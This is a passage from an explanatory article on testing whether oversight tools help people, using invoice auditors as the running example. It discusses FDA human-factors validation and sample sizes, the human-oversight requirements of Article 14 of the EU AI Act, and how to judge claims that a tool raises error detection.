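A realistic error rate also makes the test longer. If 5% of cases contain an error, an auditor has to review 480 cases to meet 24 errors, which takes 40 hours at five minutes each. At 20%, it takes ten hours. The company could use the higher rate and report that it did. Alternatively, with the auditors' agreement, it could plant errors in their ordinary work over several months and remove any they miss before it pays an invoice twice. This takes longer, but the auditors don't know when they are being tested.

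### What medical-device testing adds

Medical device manufacturers have a similar problem, because a well-made infusion pump is still dangerous if nurses misread its display. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends human-factors validation, a test at the end of development in which representative users operate the device. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes the test's purpose as finding use errors that could cause serious harm and checking that the measures against them work.

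The manufacturer first has to describe its users, including their training, eyesight, experience with similar devices and willingness to learn a new one. It also has to describe where they work, since poor lighting, for example, can make a display hard to read. It then identifies the critical tasks, which could seriously harm someone if a user did them wrong or not at all. Smaller tests during development help it find and fix problems before the final test.

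The FDA recommends ranking these problems by how severe the harm would be, with less weight on their probability, because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine and many errors are impossible to anticipate without watching people use the device. Developers of oversight tools could do the same. For the invoice auditors, noticing a payment to a fraudster would be a critical task, but noticing a misspelled street name would not.

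Schmitt reports in *FDA Stresses Human Factors Design For Home-Use Devices* that the FDA reminds firms to enrol at least 15 people in usability studies, although Pete Carstensen, a former human-factors expert at the agency, advocated more. Fifteen is far below 173 because the aim is to find problems and redesign the device, not to measure how common the problems are. A group of 15 has a 96% chance of including someone who has a problem that affects a fifth of users, and a 79% chance if the problem affects a tenth.

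Fifteen people are not enough to show that a problem is rare. If all 15 do a task correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%. Fifteen people judging one case each also could not show that detection had risen from 40% to 55%. The FDA set its minimum for a different purpose, so a company cannot use it to justify a small study of uplift.

The FDA revised the guidance in August 2026, but according to *FDA updates landmark human factors guidance medical devices* (2026), by the consultancy Emergo by UL, the revision did not fundamentally change what the agency expects of validation testing. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can use another approach if it satisfies the law. However, where mistakes in using a device could cause serious harm, the FDA thinks manufacturers should submit human-factors data before they market it. A separate FDA document, *Content of Human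 Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), ties the amount of information they submit to the risk. Interpretability tools do not routinely go through any comparable process.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and credit decisions.

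As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or override the output and to stop the system. The article specifically says that the system should enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

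User studies can measure most of these abilities. Interpreting an output correctly is part of comprehension, and overriding a wrong one is part of appropriate reliance. But Article 14 does not require a user study. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures defined in advance, but it doesn't say that the tests must involve the people who will oversee the system. A provider could add an explanation screen and a stop button, document both, and argue that it has complied without watching anyone use them. It would then have little evidence that the oversight was effective, as Article 14 requires.

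The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it, the National Law Review reported. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Providers have time to run a crossover study before these dates.

### Reading a claim that a tool works

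Suppose the company announces that auditors find 38% more errors with its tool. A rise from 40% to 55% is a relative increase of about 38%, but so is a rise from 4% to 5.5%, so readers need the rates with and without the tool.

If the "auditors" in a user test were AI agents or the developers' colleagues, the result may not apply to the people who would use the tool at work. A careful announcement gives the number of people as well as the number of judgments, since "480 judgments" could come from 480 auditors or from 20.

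How to interpret a user test depends on what the tool was compared with. If auditors using a tool that highlights parts of invoices do better than a group with no tool, a checklist might have helped them as much. If the same auditors worked first without the tool and then with it, some of the gain may come from practice. If the tool also gives a verdict on each invoice, the test needs a group that saw only the verdict, to measure what the highlights add.

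A reader should find out who chose the errors in a user test, how many kinds there were, and what share of the cases were faulty. Auditors might do 15 points better with a tool when its developers have planted errors in half of the invoices, yet do no better on the one invoice in a thousand that matters most. Results on cases where the tool was wrong are also useful, because they show whether auditors were checking the tool's highlights or just following them.

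The announcement mentions errors found, but to judge what changed, a reader also needs to know about false alarms, time, and whether anyone corrected the errors. If false alarms rose from 10% to 18%, the auditors may just have become more suspicious. If each invoice took twice as long, the company could perhaps have achieved the same result by giving its auditors more time.
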